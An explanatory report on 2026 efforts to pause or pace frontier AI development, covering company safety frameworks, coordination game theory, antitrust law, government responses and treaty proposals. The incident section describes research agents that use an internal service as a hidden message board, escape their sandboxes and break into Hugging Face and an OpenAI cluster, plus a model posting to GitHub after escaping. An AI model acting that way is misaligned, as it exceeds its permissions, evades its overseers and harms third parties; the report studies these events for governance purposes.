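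OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of capability. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and one at the Critical level could open up new ones. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks of a High model before releasing it, and at the Critical level it must also have safeguards during development. The April 2025 version also called for a halt to further development at the Critical level until OpenAI had worked out what those safeguards should be.

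| | Anthropic until February 2026 | Anthropic since February 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Pause if the safeguards are not ready | Delay only if it has a clear lead or if all close rivals are demonstrably safe | Safeguards during development at the Critical level, and a halt until it has defined them | Put development or deployment on hold, or add other precautions |
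| Release | None without the required safeguards | Same conditions as for training, plus regular public reports that weigh risks against benefits | None at the High level without sufficient safeguards | Only after an internal body accepts the safety case |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two, with approval from the board and a trust if the case rests largely on rivals' risks | Company leaders, advised by an internal group and overseen by a board committee | Internal councils |
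| If a rival goes ahead | Anthropic may revise the policy | No promise to stop alone | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, on four conditions | Adoption may depend on what others do |

All of these policies leave the final decision on whether to stop to people inside the company, and all allow for rivals that do not stop. OpenAI added its clause on rivals in April 2025. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

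Those conditions are stricter than matching the competition, but they offer less protection the more reckless a rival is. If the rival has no safeguards, almost any safeguard at OpenAI would be stronger. Once a dangerous system is available to everyone, OpenAI can also more easily argue that a second one adds little risk.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of May 2024 let the company add precautions, such as more precise tests, instead of stopping. In February 2025 the company added that its safeguards would protect society only if other developers provided similar ones, and that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too.

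### Anthropic withdraws its promise

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, summarises the old policy as a commitment to pause if the company could not keep risk at an acceptable level. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The most demanding safeguards are now only recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

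Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. It also cited ambiguous test results and a political climate hostile to regulation. Some safeguards it had envisaged, such as security against the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company to provide. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

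*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the person who led the revision, points out that Anthropic had always been able to change the policy and had warned that it might if other developers made no similar commitments. The post accepts that people easily got the impression of a binding promise and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

Anthropic may be right about the consequences of pausing alone, but any developer in a race could make the same argument, including the least careful one. The timing also weakens the case for relying on such promises. By Anthropic's own account, the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it withdrew the promise before anyone could see whether the company would keep it.

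Anthropic still makes two conditional promises to delay, both concerning what it calls highly capable models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. If it has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If instead it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it is also free to pause in any other circumstances.

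### The Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's pauses

That summer, OpenAI faced a test of its willingness to stop. In May and June 2026, it was training several research models that it did not intend to release, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. Agents based on these models ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have kept them off the internet and, in many cases, apart from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one agent left a note for others on 12 May in Artifactory, an internal service for installing software. The agents used the service as a message board and exploited it to reach the internet.

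An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. But the leaders who handled the service's outage in early July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory and restarted its cybersecurity tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board. The test that led to the incident contained 898 problems, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these problems searched the internet for solutions. They took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to begin stopping the tests, eight days after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

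OpenAI already had a system that monitored the reasoning of many of its models, but it was not running on these tests. The company estimates that an improved version of the system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

The first stops were limited in scope. OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach, delayed its frontier reinforcement learning runs, and paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that the company had also recently paused a different model that escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code.

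On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra, which it said had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company expanded its safety testing, paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, and slowed Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. This is the clearest case of a written threshold slowing a frontier developer, and OpenAI acted without waiting for proof of the danger. Some training of Astra continued under the stricter rules.

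OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI gave the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons. The announced pause did not cover pretraining. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August, while staff ran smaller ones to check the models' behaviour and the new safeguards.

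OpenAI used the time to strengthen its sandboxes, cut more of them off from the internet and move staff to security and alignment. It made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra, it extended this to every use of tools by the model. Responders must now pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the inference compute of the work it covers.

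Neither of these August posts identifies who ordered the two-week pause. Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which company leaders can accept or reject. After the incident, OpenAI promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

Despite the new safeguards, there was another failure when a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company reports that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe. It requires one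 review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

Only the measures for Astra clearly followed from a threshold that OpenAI had written in advance. The July and September stops followed containment failures. The model behind most of the July attack was for internal use only, so a rule against releasing dangerous models could not have prevented the damage. OpenAI acknowledged that it needed a broader approach than its existing framework. It deserves some credit for stopping work its policy had not singled out, but outsiders would struggle to predict when the company will stop if its policy depends on such decisions.

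### Anthropic's threshold and its six-week delay

A doubling of the pace of AI progress is one way to meet Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. The other is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. To illustrate a doubling, Anthropic supposes that compute and the efficiency of methods each improve threefold in a year, which makes an effective gain of

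3 × 3 = 9

At double the rate, one year brings two years' progress, a gain of 9² = 81.

Anthropic declared on 10 November that it had met the threshold, a day after judging that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The two judgements are compatible, because the earlier one was about a single model and the later one was about where the research was heading. But Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, so outsiders could not check the forecast.

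METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. By METR's calculation, figures in the private version of Anthropic's August report implied that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Zinner adds, however, that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then. A promise to stop at exactly 2 would have depended on a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in the measurement.

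Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop. Its policy called for ambitious research on security, comprehensive logs of its AI development with AI systems checking them for suspicious behaviour, and systematic tests of its models' alignment. Anthropic also had to develop internal testing that finds more ways around its safeguards than its outside bounty hunters do, and to publish its progress for external review. Neither of its conditional promises to delay seems to have applied. They required clear evidence that no competitor was close behind, or strong evidence that all competitors had contained the risk. Before February 2026, the policy would have obliged Anthropic to pause if it met a threshold without the required safeguards.

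Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, disclosed on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company was postponing the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces the explanation that Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and better security for the model's weights than it had at the time. No incident had prompted the decision. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company would extend the delay if necessary. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic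 had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week stop would use up half of a three-month lead if rivals kept their pace and the company's own research made no progress. The actual loss is probably smaller, since Anthropic postponed only one stage of training and its researchers could still improve their methods. Investors did not seem worried, as Anthropic's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), but one day's trading is weak evidence of how much a delay harms a company.

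Amodei also made a much larger promise in passing. He believes that AI can be built safely and wrote that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The promise is conditional, but it has no test, no threshold and nobody outside the company to decide whether the condition has been met. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

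The stops of 2026 show that a frontier company can interrupt valuable work when it fears for its own security or doubts its safeguards. OpenAI's two general pauses lasted two weeks and eleven days, and Anthropic's delay is due to end in January. In each case the company chose what to stop and when to resume, and stopping also served its own interest in preventing theft and further break-ins. No frontier developer is known to have maintained a long stop while a rival overtook it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes a growing consensus among executives and researchers at the leading companies that progress may soon have to slow, but that no company can risk slowing down alone.

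## Agreements between AI companies to slow down together

A company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, which continue the work it was worried about. If they slow down too, it keeps its position and everyone gains time to make the models safer. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, follows the philosopher Amanda Askell and co-authors in calling this a collective action problem. Every developer would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes it does better by defecting.

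The table puts invented scores on the choice for two laboratories, A and B. A's score comes first, and higher is better.

| | B slows down | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A scores one point more by continuing. B reasons in the same way, so both continue and score 1 when they could have scored 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to slow down does not solve it, because each laboratory would gain by breaking the promise. The risk of discovery might. Suppose the scores are monthly, the slowdown is meant to last *n* months, and B returns to full speed as soon as it finds A cheating. If A cheats for *d* months before B finds out, A scores 4*d* + (*n* − *d*) instead of 3*n*, so cheating pays only if

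*d* > 2*n*/3

In a six-month slowdown, A would have to stay hidden for more than four months. This calculation leaves out the possibility that a few months of secret work would give A a permanent lead. Anthropic called the incentive to defect quietly "enormous" for a similar reason, since whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead.

The laboratories may not be in a prisoner's dilemma. An executive who fears that an uncontrolled race will end in catastrophe might value racing ahead while the other laboratory slows down at only 2 instead of 4. If *p* is the probability that B slows down, slowing down is then worth 3*p* to A and continuing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so A should slow down when *p* is above one half. The threshold rises with more rivals. If A had four, and any one of them could ruin the agreement by continuing, each would have to be about 84 per cent likely to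 slow down, assuming that they decide independently.

Game theorists call this second case an assurance game. Anthropic's offer to slow down if others verifiably do the same makes sense in such a game, because companies need little more than good evidence about their rivals to slow down together. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company with the same evidence would be tempted to race ahead unless it expected its rivals to notice.

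### Pausing when a model fails a test

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a way for AI developers to coordinate a pause without setting its date in advance. Felstead considers theirs the most developed proposal of its kind. By his account, developers would test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause work on it, and other developers, once notified, would pause work on similar models. The developers would then investigate the capability, find ways to reduce the danger, and resume work once defined safety thresholds were met.

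If one laboratory found that its new model could attack a power grid unaided, its rivals would have to stop work on similar models, even if their own had passed every test so far. Such an agreement specifies what starts the pause and what ends it, which the 2023 open letter did not, and it does not restrict unrelated research.

Much would depend on how "similar" was interpreted. Developers keep the details of their models secret, so a rival could often argue that its own was different. The notice would also reveal that the capability was within reach, which would help anyone inclined to cheat. A failed test would cost the whole industry money, so developers would have even more reason to read an ambiguous result as a pass. Anthropic's trouble interpreting its biology tests suggests that ambiguous results would be common.

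Alaga and Schuett described several versions of a coordinated pause. In the voluntary one, each laboratory decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. In the contractual one, the laboratories sign an agreement that commits them to pause. In an intermediate version, each laboratory signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This way, the company with the most to lose from a pause doesn't judge its own model, and rivals don't have to give one another access to their models.

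### The proposals of June to November 2026

Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* on 4 June 2026. In it, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that they wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". They wrote that a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. The checks would also have to prevent anyone from using the slowdown to jump ahead in secret. Governments have built verification systems for other technologies, including one for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but Anthropic pointed out that these took decades and that AI developers do not have that long.

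Anthropic proposed to build the means of stopping, said that it expected to use them if others did, and promised research and meetings in the meantime. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) describes the company as calling on the major laboratories to decelerate or pause, which goes further than Anthropic's proposal.

*Pacing the Frontier*, the July statement by employees of frontier companies, was similarly limited. It asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down. Its signatories, whose number has since grown to 1,386, include Amodei; the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao; Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind; and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe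 Superintelligence.

The signatories who added comments did so in a personal capacity, and their views varied. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped the laboratories would start designing the mechanisms before the government became involved. Sutskever thought pacing could work only internationally and warned that doing it badly could make things worse.

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei went further and asked companies to slow down now. His reasons were that AI progress had been much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face incident had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers). He argued that if slowing down gave alignment researchers even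 one or two extra years before models reach critical capabilities, they could use that time to greatly reduce the risk.

He insisted that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take long enough to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access like that of an employee. These embedded evaluators check that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help to assess the alignment of its training processes as well as its finished models.
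2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and asked governments to require it of the other companies. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Evaluators who work alongside the staff can see a training run as it happens and hear the engineers' concerns, which a test of the finished model would not reveal. But bank supervisors have legal authority, whereas a company that invites evaluators in can also decide what they may publish. Anthropic did so when it redacted METR's autumn assessment, on the grounds that the missing evidence would help other developers go faster.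 That was a fair reason for a company worried about the pace of progress, but the redactions left rivals, whom a joint slowdown has to convince, with less evidence.

According to Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, replied within hours that "Dario is right", and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said his company would adopt similar steps. Musk's reply did not commit xAI to anything.

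On 30 November Amodei and Altman published separate essays. Mowshowitz writes that Amodei's included principles for legislation, among them a speed limit meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Faisal (2026) reports in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* that Amodei wanted companies to wait 60 to 90 days before deploying new capabilities, and that Altman argued for more coordination between the leading laboratories. By then Amodei was asking for a legal requirement rather than a voluntary agreement between companies. In September he had acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination "are legally challenging, and will require government support".

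### Why an agreement to pause may be illegal

The legal difficulty is antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". American courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs their benefits for competition against their harms. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, meaning unlawful regardless of the reasons for them. The classic examples are agreements to fix prices or limit output. If rival steelmakers agreed to make less steel, they could not defend the agreement by showing that it reduced air pollution.

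In a coordinated pause, rival companies would agree to hold back new products, which a court might treat as a limit on output. Felstead finds that the antitrust risk depends on how the pause is arranged. A laboratory that decides to pause on its own faces little risk, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements. A formal agreement to pause carries the greatest risk. A pause run through a shared auditor is easier to defend because the laboratories make no contract with one another, but one company's failed test would still restrict another company's output.

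The terms that would prevent cheating on a pause would also help an antitrust plaintiff prove that an agreement existed and what it required. The laboratories would write down what each had promised, notify one another of failed tests, allow compliance checks and set consequences for breaking the promise. Voluntary pausing without such terms therefore carries the least legal risk, but it is also the least likely to last, because each laboratory has an incentive to keep working while the others pause.

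A laboratory that persuaded a court to apply the rule of reason could still lose. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition produces better results, so defendants cannot argue that it is too dangerous for their industry. Felstead sees some merit in the reply that AI is different in kind, because the potential harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people outside any transaction. But companies might avoid even agreements that a court would eventually uphold, because they would risk years of litigation, triple damages, class actions, and suits by state attorneys general, who need not follow federal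 enforcement policy.

Federal regulators could help by publishing guidance on safety agreements, although it would not bind the states or private plaintiffs. When Felstead wrote in June, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors, and several submissions asked for protection for AI safety work. A statute would remove most of the antitrust problem. If Congress required every frontier developer to stop at a specified capability threshold, a developer that stopped would be obeying the law rather than conspiring with its competitors. Felstead saw no sign that such a statute was coming. He also opposes a general exemption, since companies could use a broad one as cover for ordinary collusion. An agreement to train fewer models would save them a great deal of money whether or not it made anyone safer.

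### The White House and its accord

The Trump administration had shown no interest in a slowdown. On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay appeared, President Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Associated Press, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Trump also likened critics of AI to "very negative forces" who raise scenarios that will not happen. Two days later Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, wanted laboratories to be accountable for what they create but considered staying ahead equally important.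 *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) relays Johnson's and Bessent's remarks from Reuters.

Their objection is strongest against the second step of Amodei's plan, which would bind only companies in democracies. StanislavKrym quotes Amodei's estimate that American frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A slowdown limited to democracies could last no longer than that lead, unless China also slowed down for some other reason. Amodei's answer was to keep the lead large by denying China advanced chips.

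On 29 September Trump announced a voluntary accord with the industry. The signatories were Trump, Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The companies promised to adopt "robust internal controls", have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work, and each set up a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. The accord also covers protections against unintended access to systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The signatories acknowledged that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law over time.

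None of the reported terms limits how fast a company may improve its models. The auditors are to report on whether a company's controls work, which is narrower than the access Amodei proposed for embedded evaluators. The accord also doesn't solve the antitrust problem. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but by Felstead's reasoning only a legal mandate would protect companies that slowed down together.

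Enforcement was similarly vague. Trump said the companies would be "policing each other" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the accord (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, objected to putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the year's hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on technology and society, wanted legal liability, regulation and a change to the race itself. But Shri Narayanan, an engineer at Jia's university, thought the accord balanced regulation with room for innovation, including in safety. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the promised measures or had promised them before.

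That same day Trump declared that he would "never stifle" the technology. The United States and China had agreed the previous week to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but he did not want to cooperate much further, asking, "Why would I want to do anything?" In terms of the payoff table, he reasoned like a player who expects to win the race and so sees little value in both sides slowing down.

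The administration was nevertheless willing to restrict AI on other grounds. In June the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing undefined national security concerns (Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*). The order limited who could use those models but did not slow the training of new ones.

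### What Chinese officials and researchers said

China's reaction in September came from several sources, which later accounts have mixed up. At a press conference on 14 September, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI, and called on all parties to work together. The Commerce Ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", a remark that reached English readers through the *Global Times*, a state-backed newspaper (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). An editorial in the same newspaper, not either ministry, called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

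They objected mainly to the terms. In the same essay, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, told the *Global Times* that Amodei accepted that pacing would eventually need China's cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead. This reading is fair, since Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Under those terms, a Chinese laboratory would slow down and stay behind. It might still accept them if it feared the danger enough, but the scores would not be an even 3 and 3.

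Chinese developers may also see less danger. Eric Xu, chairman of Huawei, said that China's laboratories could not yet see the risks that American ones report, and concluded that they should build faster (Stan (2026), in *‘Speed up their pace’*). Amodei had said something similar about 2023, when he thought models were too weak for researchers to learn much from a slowdown. If Xu is right, Chinese companies will become interested in slowing down only as they catch up, when American companies would have the least lead left to give up.

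Some of China's leading AI advisers discussed the November essays at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December. International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (2026) and Faisal relay their remarks from the South China Morning Post. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount". He would restrict only systems that can exceed their original design parameters or change their own objectives. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, thought evidence and market forces should set the pace rather than a handful of chief executives. He suggested treating AI like civil aviation, with strict safety requirements and freedom to innovate.

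The two sides are closer on safety rules than on speed. Amodei had used the same comparison with aviation in proposing that models be tested before release. Gao's exception could also cover much of the automated research that worries Anthropic, since many people fear that recursive self-improvement will produce systems that can change their own objectives. It is hard to know when a model has become such a system. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the panel, warned that even the leading companies might not know in advance when a model would exceed the limits they had set. His warning supports Amodei's case for caution more than Gao's case for targeted rules, because a regulator cannot restrict only the dangerous systems if nobody can identify them in time. These men advise the government but do not speak for it, and the forum produced no new rule.

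### Self-interest and its price

Critics in both countries suspected the companies' motives. Fudan University noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially for a stock market listing, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, only days before its June essay. Global Times said the companies made the September appeals to maintain their market dominance, and noted that they were adding computing power, releasing models and preparing to sell shares. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, makes a less sinister version of the argument, that spending billions on a race for the most capable model may not be the best sales pitch.

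A joint slowdown would benefit the leading companies by preserving the current ranking and postponing some enormous bills while their existing models continued to earn money. Large companies can also afford expensive mandatory audits more easily than new ones can. These advantages don't make the danger less real, but they are a reason to look closely at the terms a company proposes.

The sacrifices companies made before any agreement are harder to explain as a commercial strategy. Besides postponing its next pretraining run, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to projects such as alignment (Rojas 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Faisal reports that the company also set out to fix more than 18,000 internal security issues. Altman said that OpenAI had slowed internal development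 "at a real competitive cost", though he appears not to have given a figure. If American progress slowed, customers could also switch to Chinese models, which are often cheaper and, by some measures, just as capable.

Even these steps benefit the companies commercially, since a company with valuable model weights gains from guarding them better. The steps look sincere but small. Both companies acted alone only for short periods, and the longer-term limits they want would also bind their competitors. One would expect this from executives who believe in the danger, but also from those who want less competition. A better test of motive would be whether a company accepts a restriction that hurts it more than its rivals, such as a limit on development speed that takes effect while it is ahead.

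### Whether progress slowed

The companies have no known agreement to slow down, and by early December 2026 no public measurement showed that frontier progress had slowed. OpenAI's loss figures and METR's study of Anthropic both point to an acceleration, but they cover much of the year and could miss a change that began in the autumn.

Individual projects did slow down. OpenAI's two general pauses lasted less than four weeks in total. On 28 September it also halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and the next day Altman told CNBC that pacing "includes sometimes not training a model". But delays of this length are small compared with the recent acceleration. If research goes twice as fast as it used to, a company that stops completely for six weeks of the year still does in the other 46 weeks what used to take 92. Anthropic's stop was only partial, and Amodei expected that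 progress under his plan would "still seem fast".

Any effect of Anthropic's delay should appear in 2027, when the model it postponed is ready. Outsiders will then have to estimate when the model would have been ready without the delay.

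## Proposed laws and treaties to halt training

A law that stopped every AI developer at the same point would remove the fear of losing ground to a domestic rival and the risk of an antitrust suit, both obstacles to a voluntary slowdown. But a national law binds only one country's developers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that an American pause might gain around six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese pause that nobody enforced elsewhere would probably gain a couple of years. Most proposals for a compulsory halt therefore call for a treaty.

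### Proposals of 2024 and 2025

An early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), appeared eight months after the open letter. It would have banned developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of compute. It left the creation of an enforcement agency to later negotiations.

*A Narrow Path* (2024) proposes a plan in three phases. Countries would first pass laws and set up institutions strong enough to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. They would then build international institutions to keep rivalry between states or a rogue project from undoing those measures. In the last phase, researchers would work out how to measure intelligence and how to build powerful AI that people can control.

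A February 2025 proposal from the campaign group PauseAI (2025) would prohibit training any general AI model that has more than 10¹² parameters, takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train or is likely to score above 86 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, unless its safety can be guaranteed. An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would also have to approve smaller runs, perhaps from a billion parameters up. The test-score rule, like the 2014 pause on virus research, depends on forecasting the result before the work is done.

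In an earlier version, PauseAI (2024) used GPT-4 as the yardstick and wanted every UN member to sign. By February the group had decided that ordinary treaty-making was too slow and wanted a process that no single country could veto. PauseAI calls its pause temporary but accepts that alignment may be unsolvable, in which case it thinks nobody should ever train such systems. It also suggests limits on publishing more efficient algorithms and on improving hardware, because it thinks training a superintelligence may eventually cost only a few thousand dollars.

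Other proposals would wait for signs of danger. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which countries would pause AI once government safety institutes judged its risks unacceptable. This resembles the companies' conditional commitments, except that government institutes would judge the risks instead of the developers. The institutes would still have to interpret ambiguous test results, as Anthropic did with its biology tests.

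The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, but it sets no limit on compute and names no body to enforce the ban. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Read literally, it would allow every training run except the one that produces a superintelligence. Nobody knows in advance which run that will be, so a government applying the statement would have to stop training at some lower level.

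*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) relies on threats instead of agreement. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief. They expect rivals to sabotage any state that makes a bid for dominance through AI, which might escalate from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They doubt that a voluntary moratorium would hold, because armed forces want the capabilities that are supposed to trigger it and neither side could verify that the other had stopped. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety's Superintelligence Strategy paper* presents the strategy as a way to "prevent catastrophic escalation".

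| | Scope | Trigger | Duration | Enforcer | Condition for ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | Development of superintelligence | None; countries should act at once | Meant to hold for 20 years | National governments, later an international oversight system | A science of AI that people can control |
| PauseAI, February 2025 | General models above limits on parameters, compute or test score | None; countries should act at once | Until the condition is met, possibly for ever | An international agency and national governments | Guaranteed safety and strong democratic control |
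| *Superintelligence Strategy* | A state's bid for dominance through AI | A rival detects the bid | As long as the threat is credible | Rival states, by sabotage | None |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Development of superintelligence | None | No fixed term | None named | Broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support |
| Scher and colleagues | Training above compute limits, and research that would undermine them | Entry into force | Unlimited, with a review every three years | A coalition led by the United States and China | Left open; suggestions include years of proven success in alignment |

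### The agreement drafted at MIRI

Scher and his colleagues at MIRI drafted a treaty of fifteen articles, with a commentary on each, as an example of what the October statement could mean in practice. They treat the numbers in it as best guesses. Scher's later study of how to verify restrictions on research builds on this draft.

The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could admit other powerful states later. The Council could act only by consensus. A technical body under a director-general would run the system. In an emergency, it could tighten or loosen the limits immediately, but these changes would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved them.

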